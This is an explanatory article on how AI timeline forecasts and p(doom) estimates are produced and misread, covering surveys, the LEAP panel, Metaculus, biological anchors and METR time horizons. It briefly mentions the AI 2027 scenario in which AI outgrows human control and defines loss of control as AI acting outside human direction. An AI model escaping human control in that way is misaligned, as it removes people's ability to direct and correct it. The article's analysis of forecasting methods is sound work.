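# AI timeline forecasts and estimates of the probability of AI doom: how they are made, how they spread online and why they differ

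## What the forecasts are about and the terms they use

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence give a date or a probability of disaster. The date, or timeline, is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do now. The probability of disaster, called p(doom), is how likely a person thinks it is that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. AI researchers, company heads, experienced forecasters and amateurs publish these estimates. Officials, investors and laboratory leaders read them because they have to plan ahead.

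On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular AI forecasts, moved its predicted dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, had warned on the social network X that AI might wipe out humanity and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade".

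The 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues state this condition, but readers can easily miss it. Their milestone is also narrower than its name suggests. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team without AI. The milestone covers only research within a company, not what happens afterwards to jobs or anyone's safety.

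Hubinger's ">10%" is only a lower bound, so 11% and 60% would both fit it. The post covers human extinction but not futures in which people survive and no longer run their own affairs. It gives no method and doesn't specify whether the figure already allows for government intervention. The deadline is also easy to get wrong. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post and then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, though a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036.

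### A timeline is a spread of probability

An AGI timeline should spread probability over many years, because a forecast that names a single year is almost certain to be wrong. Any one date in a headline summarizes that spread. The table below shows an invented example of a forecast made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
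|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% |
| 2030 | 9% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% (4% a year) | 70% |
| 2037–2046 | 14% | 84% |
| 2047–2056 | 6% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2028. The median year, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, is 2031. The 90% year is 2056. "AGI in 2028", "AGI in 2031" and "AGI may take until 2056" are all fair reports of the same opinion, though the first is weaker than it sounds, since the forecaster thinks there is a 78% chance that 2028 will end without AGI. The forecast has no average year, because the forecaster gives some probability to AGI never arriving, and "never" has no date to average.

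AI timelines usually have this shape, which statisticians call right-skewed because a long tail stretches to the right, towards later dates. One reason for the skew is that a milestone that has not arrived yet can come tomorrow at the earliest, but there is no limit on how late it can come. The AI Futures Project gave another reason in an exchange with a reader. It expects growth in computing power and in the research workforce to slow in later years, so if AI does not reach the milestone early, the remaining probability is spread over a longer period.

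Real forecasts show the same pattern. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that an "Automated Coder" would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead therefore put 60 percentage points of probability on the first three and a half years, 20 on the next five, and 20 on everything after that. This distribution is typical, though the November update has since replaced these dates.

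The difference between mode and median matters most when a forecast is named after a year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and then, in one of two endings, rapidly outgrows human control. The newsletter post that launched the scenario, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, but he and his colleagues kept the story in 2027 because that was still the most likely single year. In November 2025 they added a note to the page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

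### Transformative AI, AGI and high-level machine intelligence

A forecast date also needs a milestone, and the three most common milestones set different tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, collects the main definitions.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the definition in 2016. Forecasters often make it measurable by setting a threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. They would then need economic statistics, rather than laboratory tests of an AI system, to tell whether transformative AI had arrived.

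Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters use different thresholds within that description. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of experts and forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses one of the stricter ones. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's AGI must outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for what it otherwise calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its definition has no explicit price limit.

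High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual term for human-level AI in surveys of AI researchers, but its definition varies between surveys. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues also describe a stricter version, common in later surveys, in which machines outperform people at every task.

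Suppose a company has an unreleased system that works as well as a typical professional in most occupations. The system meets Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, but not the stricter one. It does not meet the expert panel's definition of AGI, because typical professionals are not in the top tenth, and it is not transformative, because it has changed nothing outside the company. Forecasters using these four definitions would therefore disagree about whether the AI they had forecast had arrived.

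Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

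Some forecasts can't be checked because they don't define what they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" but didn't define AGI. Lee asks how anyone will judge that prediction when the year is up.

### What counts as doom

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes p(doom) as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That term covers extinction, in which no human beings are left alive, and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot bring them back under it. A permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives and lives in comfort, but one that ends after a month does not.

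People do not keep to these distinctions. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include a collapse of civilisation from which humanity might recover. "X-risk", short for existential risk, is used just as loosely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it only for extinction by AI and says so at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), but most people who quote a p(doom) do not explain how they are using the term.

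The wider definition of doom gives a probability at least as high as the narrower one. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 10% chance that people survive but permanently lose control would answer 5% if asked about extinction and 15% if asked about existential catastrophe. Two people with these same views can appear to differ by a factor of three if they interpret "doom" differently.

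### What kind of probability this is

When a weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, anyone can collect the days with that forecast and count how many were wet. AI will cause human extinction once or not at all, so there is nothing to count. A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. One way to give it meaning is through bets. A person whose probability is 10% should be indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize for drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. (For extinction the bet is imaginary, as no winner could collect.)

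Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has offered such figures himself, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates these probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. His warning about precision is fair, but subjective probabilities must still be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 15% to extinction by 2036 cannot consistently give 10% to existential catastrophe by 2100, because the second event includes the first. Rough numbers can also inform decisions. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

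Many of the figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. The link between a conditional figure and a plain one is simple arithmetic:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe if no AGI)

A forecaster might give a 60% chance that someone builds AGI by 2040, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a negligible chance of AI catastrophe without AGI. The plain probability of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. Both the 20% and the 12% describe the same belief, so a list that puts one person's conditional figure beside another person's plain one mixes two different quantities.

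Forecast dates are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecasts. The middle of their probability range for AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 is 50%. A reader who accepts that number but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival before 2028 should put the overall probability at 35%. In August 2026 their group, the AI Futures Project, acknowledged that its documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its authors had been assuming none. It decided that its future forecasts would assume the fastest technically feasible pace.

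Conditional probability also explains why a median can move later even when nothing unexpected has happened. If 2028 ends without AGI, the invented forecaster in the table has to drop the 22% assigned to 2027 and 2028 and scale the remaining 78% up to 100%. Half of the rescaled probability falls by the end of 2034, so the median moves from 2031 to 2034. The forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2027 or 2028, which the forecaster already considered likely.

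### Who publishes the figures, and where

Besides AI researchers, the people whose forecasts come up most often are superforecasters, generalists who ranked among the most accurate entrants in earlier forecasting tournaments. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes them as the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events. Most of that record comes from questions with an answer within months or a few years, and forecasting as far ahead as 2050 is a different task.

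Little of this work appears in academic journals. Sarma and colleagues found most of it on research groups' blogs, discussion forums and forecasting platforms. LessWrong is a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, such as *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which explains how that year's progress affected his own forecast. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities for questions that have written rules for deciding the answer, and the site combines them into a community forecast. Substack hosts newsletters, including those of the AI Futures Project and Astral Codex Ten. Podcasts give forecasters hours to explain their views, and episodes are sometimes shared on the forums too. One that Rob Wiblin recorded in January 2026, on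 why opinion about timelines had swung one way and then the other during 2025, was also posted on the EA Forum. X carries short public posts like Hubinger's, which have room for little more than a number.

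## How surveys, panels and crowd forecasts produce a figure

Many published dates and probabilities summarize the answers of hundreds or thousands of people. The organizers choose whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers, and these choices can move a forecast date by decades.

### An early survey and its outliers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that match a typical person in most professions. The median answer for the 50% date was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

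The mean and median differ because respondents could pick any year up to 5000. The earliest option, 2012, was not much earlier than the median, but a few people could answer centuries later and raise the mean. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same whether the latest answer is 2150 or 5000. Müller and Bostrom left out the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% date. Including them would have made the mean meaningless but barely changed the median.

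The mix of respondents also affected the average. Müller and Bostrom wrote to people from four groups: a conference on the philosophy of AI, two conferences on artificial general intelligence, a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. About 65% of the general-intelligence group replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The general-intelligence group also gave the highest average probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, at 24%, compared with 8% among the most cited authors. The overall average was 18%, but it would have been 14% if each group had counted equally.

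### Whom AI Impacts asked in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, tried to reach a broader sample with surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The last was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the full results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after they collected the answers.

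"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), about 21,800 people, and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. In October 2023 they invited these researchers to take a survey on "the future of AI progress", without saying that it would cover extinction. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses.

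With a response rate that low, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of both groups. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Most such traits had little connection with forecasts, which is reassuring, but the comparison can only detect bias linked to visible traits such as seniority or employer. It would miss a bias that arose because researchers who find such questions silly ignored the survey.

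Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. Committed believers are therefore less likely to have dominated the results, but it also means many of the forecasts came from people who had not thought much about the question.

### From three answers to one curve

Respondents who were asked about timing each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half estimated how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

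Each person's answers gave only three points, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to them. Gamma distributions are right-skewed curves that start at zero, and two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve. They used the pair that brought the curve closest to the three points. The fitted curve gives a probability for every year, including years the respondent never mentioned.

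The next step is to average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and n people answered, the group's forecast is:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The survey's "50% year" is the year in which this average reaches 50%. In an invented example with three respondents, Ana's own median is 5 years away, Ben's is 20 and Chloe's is 80.

| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
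|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 29% | 8% | 38% |
| 20 | 94% | 50% | 16% | 53% |
| 40 | over 99% | 75% | 29% | 68% |
| 80 | nearly 100% | 94% | 50% | 81% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 17 years, which is not the median of any of the three. Averaging their medians would have given 35 years, mostly because Chloe's is so late. The averaged curve passes 10% within two years, and about three quarters of the probability at that point comes from Ana. Likewise, the survey's 10% year can be very early because a minority of respondents expects the milestone soon, even if most think it is far away.

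Averaging curves also solves Müller and Bostrom's problem with "never". Grace and colleagues recorded that answer as 100 million years, so a single "never" would have made an ordinary average of 1,714 answers about 58,000 years later. When they average curves, a "never" adds almost no probability to any year.

The method is weaker for distant dates. A respondent who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead gave no estimate for 2116. If the group's curve reaches 50% only in that year, the result depends partly on the shape of the gamma distribution, not just on people's answers.

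### What the researchers forecast in 2023

Grace and colleagues used the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast, which assumed no serious disruption to scientific work, gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, those years were 2029 and 2060.

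The 50% year therefore moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, after moving only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The wider range of venues in the 2023 survey does not seem to explain the shift, because respondents who had published at the two conferences surveyed in 2022 gave nearly the same forecasts as everyone else. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and governments began to debate AI regulation.

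These figures record what researchers thought in October 2023, more than three years ago. AlexChalk (2025) asked EA Forum readers for more recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

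### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would reach "full automation of labor", meaning that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence.

The gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The time companies need to adopt the technology does not justify the later date either. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, but both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

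Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the difference, but they point to two features of the survey. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. It seems plausible that picturing a particular job that is hard to automate makes people more cautious than thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

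A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people either to receive fixed probabilities and give years, or to receive fixed years and give probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's combined 50% date was 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's was 2057, 34 years away. Because the assignment was random, the difference is much more likely to come from the format than from chance. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

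As a rough check, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93 years they gave for full automation of labor. That is some reason to prefer the 24-year figure as a summary of what researchers believed, although progress in separate areas does not directly give a date for AI that can do everything.

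### Why the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%

All respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. These are conditional probabilities, since respondents answered on the assumption that such AI would exist at some point.

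Each respondent then received one of three more direct questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this, and the third repeated the first question with a limit of 100 years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The 655 people who answered the third question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

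Ten invented answers reproduce both of these figures:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 144, so the mean is 14.4%. The two most pessimistic people contribute 100 of those 144 points. If the last person had said 95% instead of 60%, the mean would have risen to 17.9% and the median stayed at 5%. A probability cannot go below zero, so when most answers are low, extreme ones can only pull the mean upwards, as late dates did in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

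Both averages are correct, but they have different uses. The median describes a respondent in the middle of the group. The mean is better for combining all the respondents' opinions, weighted equally, into a single probability, as Grace and colleagues did when they averaged the timeline curves. Neither shows how much people disagree. In the invented group, four people out of ten gave at least 10%, and in the real survey 41% did on this version of the question. Saying that the typical researcher gives 5% leaves quite a different impression from saying that four in ten give at least 10%, though both are fair descriptions of the same answers.

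The answers to the three versions also show how loosely people attach numbers to such events. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the narrower question should have produced lower answers. Instead, 51% of the people asked it gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the broader question. The gap is small and different people answered the two versions, so the difference may be due to chance, but the survey does not show the expected drop.

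People who said they had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether thinking about the risk makes people take it more seriously or whether people who are already worried spend more time thinking about it.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to the same group of people every month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Panelists give written reasons along with their numbers. The institute also surveys members of the public for comparison.

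The main advantage of a fixed panel is that a change in the average can't come simply from asking different people. The institute can also mix distant questions, such as forecasts about 2100, with ones that will soon have an answer, so that the groups' accuracy can be compared. In spring 2026, for example, it asked when an AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

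But some important questions have no such clear answer. The institute wanted to know whether AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, but people may still disagree about that in 2030. It therefore asked panelists to predict how the panel would vote on the question in 2030, so that it can count the votes then and score the predictions. This method led to an error in one of the panel's first published results.

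### When a share of votes became a probability

*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the EA Forum in November 2025, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer by itself. The accompanying report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presented the figure the same way.

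But the institute had asked the panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. Readers on the forum noticed that this percentage is not the probability of rapid progress. Similarly, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election.

Two invented panelists show how much this matters. Dora thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 17% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her expected share of votes is:

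0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 23%

Emil thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance. He expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and only 3% if it doesn't:

0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 3% ≈ 23%

Emil considers rapid progress three times as likely as Dora does, yet they give the same answer. Readers can't infer from the 23% what either of them believes about AI without also knowing what they believe about the panel.

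Even the expected share is the best answer only because the institute scores these forecasts by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the possible outcomes. Under absolute error, Dora would do best to answer 17%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Probably few panelists worked this out during a long survey. At least one said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others may well have given their own probability of rapid progress without noticing. The answers are probably a mixture of different quantities, and no change to the report can separate them.

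By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. The corrected text gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to say the state of AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about the panel's judgement, because this allows it to reward accurate forecasts, and argued that the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings. That is a reasonable defence of the report as a whole, but the 23% still does not measure how likely experts think rapid progress is, and anyone who quotes the original sentence repeats the mistake.

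### What the panel said about AGI in 2026

The eighth round (Wave 8) ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question about AGI. The question used the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition of AGI, which is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The system must meet this standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, compared with how well people performed in 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a later round on catastrophic risks.

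A footnote to the institute's summary gives a different test, in which the system must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could outdo nine out of ten professionals and still fall well short of the best. The forecasts below use the definition in the main text, which the institute says it gave to panelists.

Here too, panelists predicted the panel's own opinion, giving the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This is an actual probability, so it avoids the worst problem with the 23% figure, but it still combines the arrival of AGI with its recognition by experts. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2045.

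The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree by 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century. A single forecaster who held all of the median expert views would give the following chances:

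| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

This forecaster's overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is only approximate for the panel, because the product of two median answers may not match any panelist's actual view. But it shows that the condition shifts the 50% date by most of a decade.

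Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists used the writer Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

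These changes are modest. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Still, over nine months the same people came to expect more from AI on average, which is better evidence of a change of mind than a difference between surveys of two groups. The shift concerns AI's impact by 2040, so we can't infer from it whether the panel's AGI dates also moved.

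### How Metaculus forms a community forecast

Any Metaculus user can forecast any open question and change the forecast at any time. For a question about a date, users spread their probability over the possible years, so there is no need to fit a curve to three points. Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, gives more weight to recent ones and averages the distributions. The community median is the date by which the averaged distribution gives the event a 50% chance of happening.

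This is similar to how Grace and colleagues combined their answers, but it produces a running forecast instead of a snapshot. The forecast can change within days of a new AI model's release. It can also change because different people take part, even if nobody changes their mind. If many enthusiasts join after an impressive product launch, the median moves earlier, and the extra weight on recent forecasts strengthens the effect. There is no list of invited people to compare the participants with.

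A question's resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding it, can matter as much as users' opinions about AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between Metaculus's criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI. The weak version consists of a handful of tests that a computer program could pass, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam. The strong version also requires the system to control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. An AI that could do all the intellectual work in an office but could not build the car would count as AGI under many definitions, but the strong question would stay open.

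Forecasters must predict when the rules will be met, whatever they mean by AGI. If they think AI will master office work in 2029 but won't be able to assemble model cars until 2033, they should answer 2033 to the strong question. A change in the community median may therefore reflect news about robots. The strong question also depends on when someone publicly announces the system, so a company that built one in secret would not bring the date forward.

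Grace and colleagues report that the median for Metaculus's strong question fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by January 2025. The 2031 figure is 16 years earlier than the superforecasters' median in LEAP's Wave 8, although the LEAP panel answered more than a year later. Some of this gap may come from the kind of people who use Metaculus, but the questions also differ. The Metaculus system has to pass a fixed list of tests, while LEAP's has to be on sale and beat most professionals in every non-physical occupation, and a majority of experts have to agree that it qualifies.

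## How models calculate an arrival date

Forecasters can calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They choose a measure of AI progress, estimate AI's current level, decide what level would correspond to the milestone, and work out how long AI will take to reach it. The best-known models differ mainly in what they measure. Most arguments about them concern how fast the measure will grow and what level is required, since nobody can observe either in advance.

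### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used computation as her measure of progress. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford that much. She counted computation in FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

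Nobody knew how many FLOPs a transformative system would need, so Cotra took her estimates from biology, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. These were her main comparisons, or anchors:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation that one human brain performs while growing up |
| Evolution | The computation that all animal brains performed over evolutionary history |
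| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes |
| Neural network | Training a network that uses as much computation as a brain, on tasks that last seconds, weeks or years |

The neural-network anchor depends heavily on the length of the tasks the network learns from. One attempt at a year-long task uses as much computation as about 30 million attempts at a one-second task, so training transformative AI takes far more computation if it has to learn from year-long projects.

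Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into one probability distribution over the computation that transformative AI would require. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast hardware would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that the largest budget that year could cover. Her median estimate was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

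### Which inputs proved wrong

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks AGI in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, but he does not blame the anchors, which had attracted most of the ridicule. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. The result barely changes if he keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours to days.

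The error was in the growth rate of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She came close on spending and hardware prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient.

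As a rough example, suppose that AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, and that effective compute grows at a constant rate.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6x, as forecast | 22 |
| 8.3x, correcting only algorithmic progress | 13 |
| 10.7x, as measured | 12 |

Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years. Cotra's actual model was more complicated, but Crox found a similar effect in Tom Davidson's 2023 version of it. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch's growth figures, his model gives 2030.

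Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less computation than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers were trying to improve. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

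Alexander blames one bad estimate for most of the error. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance. If Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress had been higher, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replied that she had hardly any other research to draw on for that figure and got nearly everything else right. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision changed about five other parts of the model, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 too. The revision shows that she had room to adjust the model, but not that she did so to reach an acceptable answer.

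The report was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had traced this to the inputs. Cotra used a range of values for the computation required but single values for the trends in hardware prices and algorithms, so the forecast did not include her uncertainty about those trends.

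### Extrapolating time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish them in minutes.

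If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the time to any longer horizon is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Suppose AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, to automate AI research. That is 414 times the horizon of Opus 4.5 in late 2025, or 8.7 doublings.

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 61 | Late 2030 |
| 4.5 months | 39 | Early 2029 |
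| 3.5 months | 30 | Mid-2028 |

METR has measured rates across this whole range, starting with its original estimate of a seven-month doubling time. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. After METR updated its measurements, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly a tenfold increase every year.

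The required horizon is harder to estimate. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reduced his estimate of the horizon needed for an Automated Coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. He did so because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Dividing the required horizon by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time. That is a large change to base on one person's impression of a new model, though it probably matters less than his decision in the same update to shorten the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

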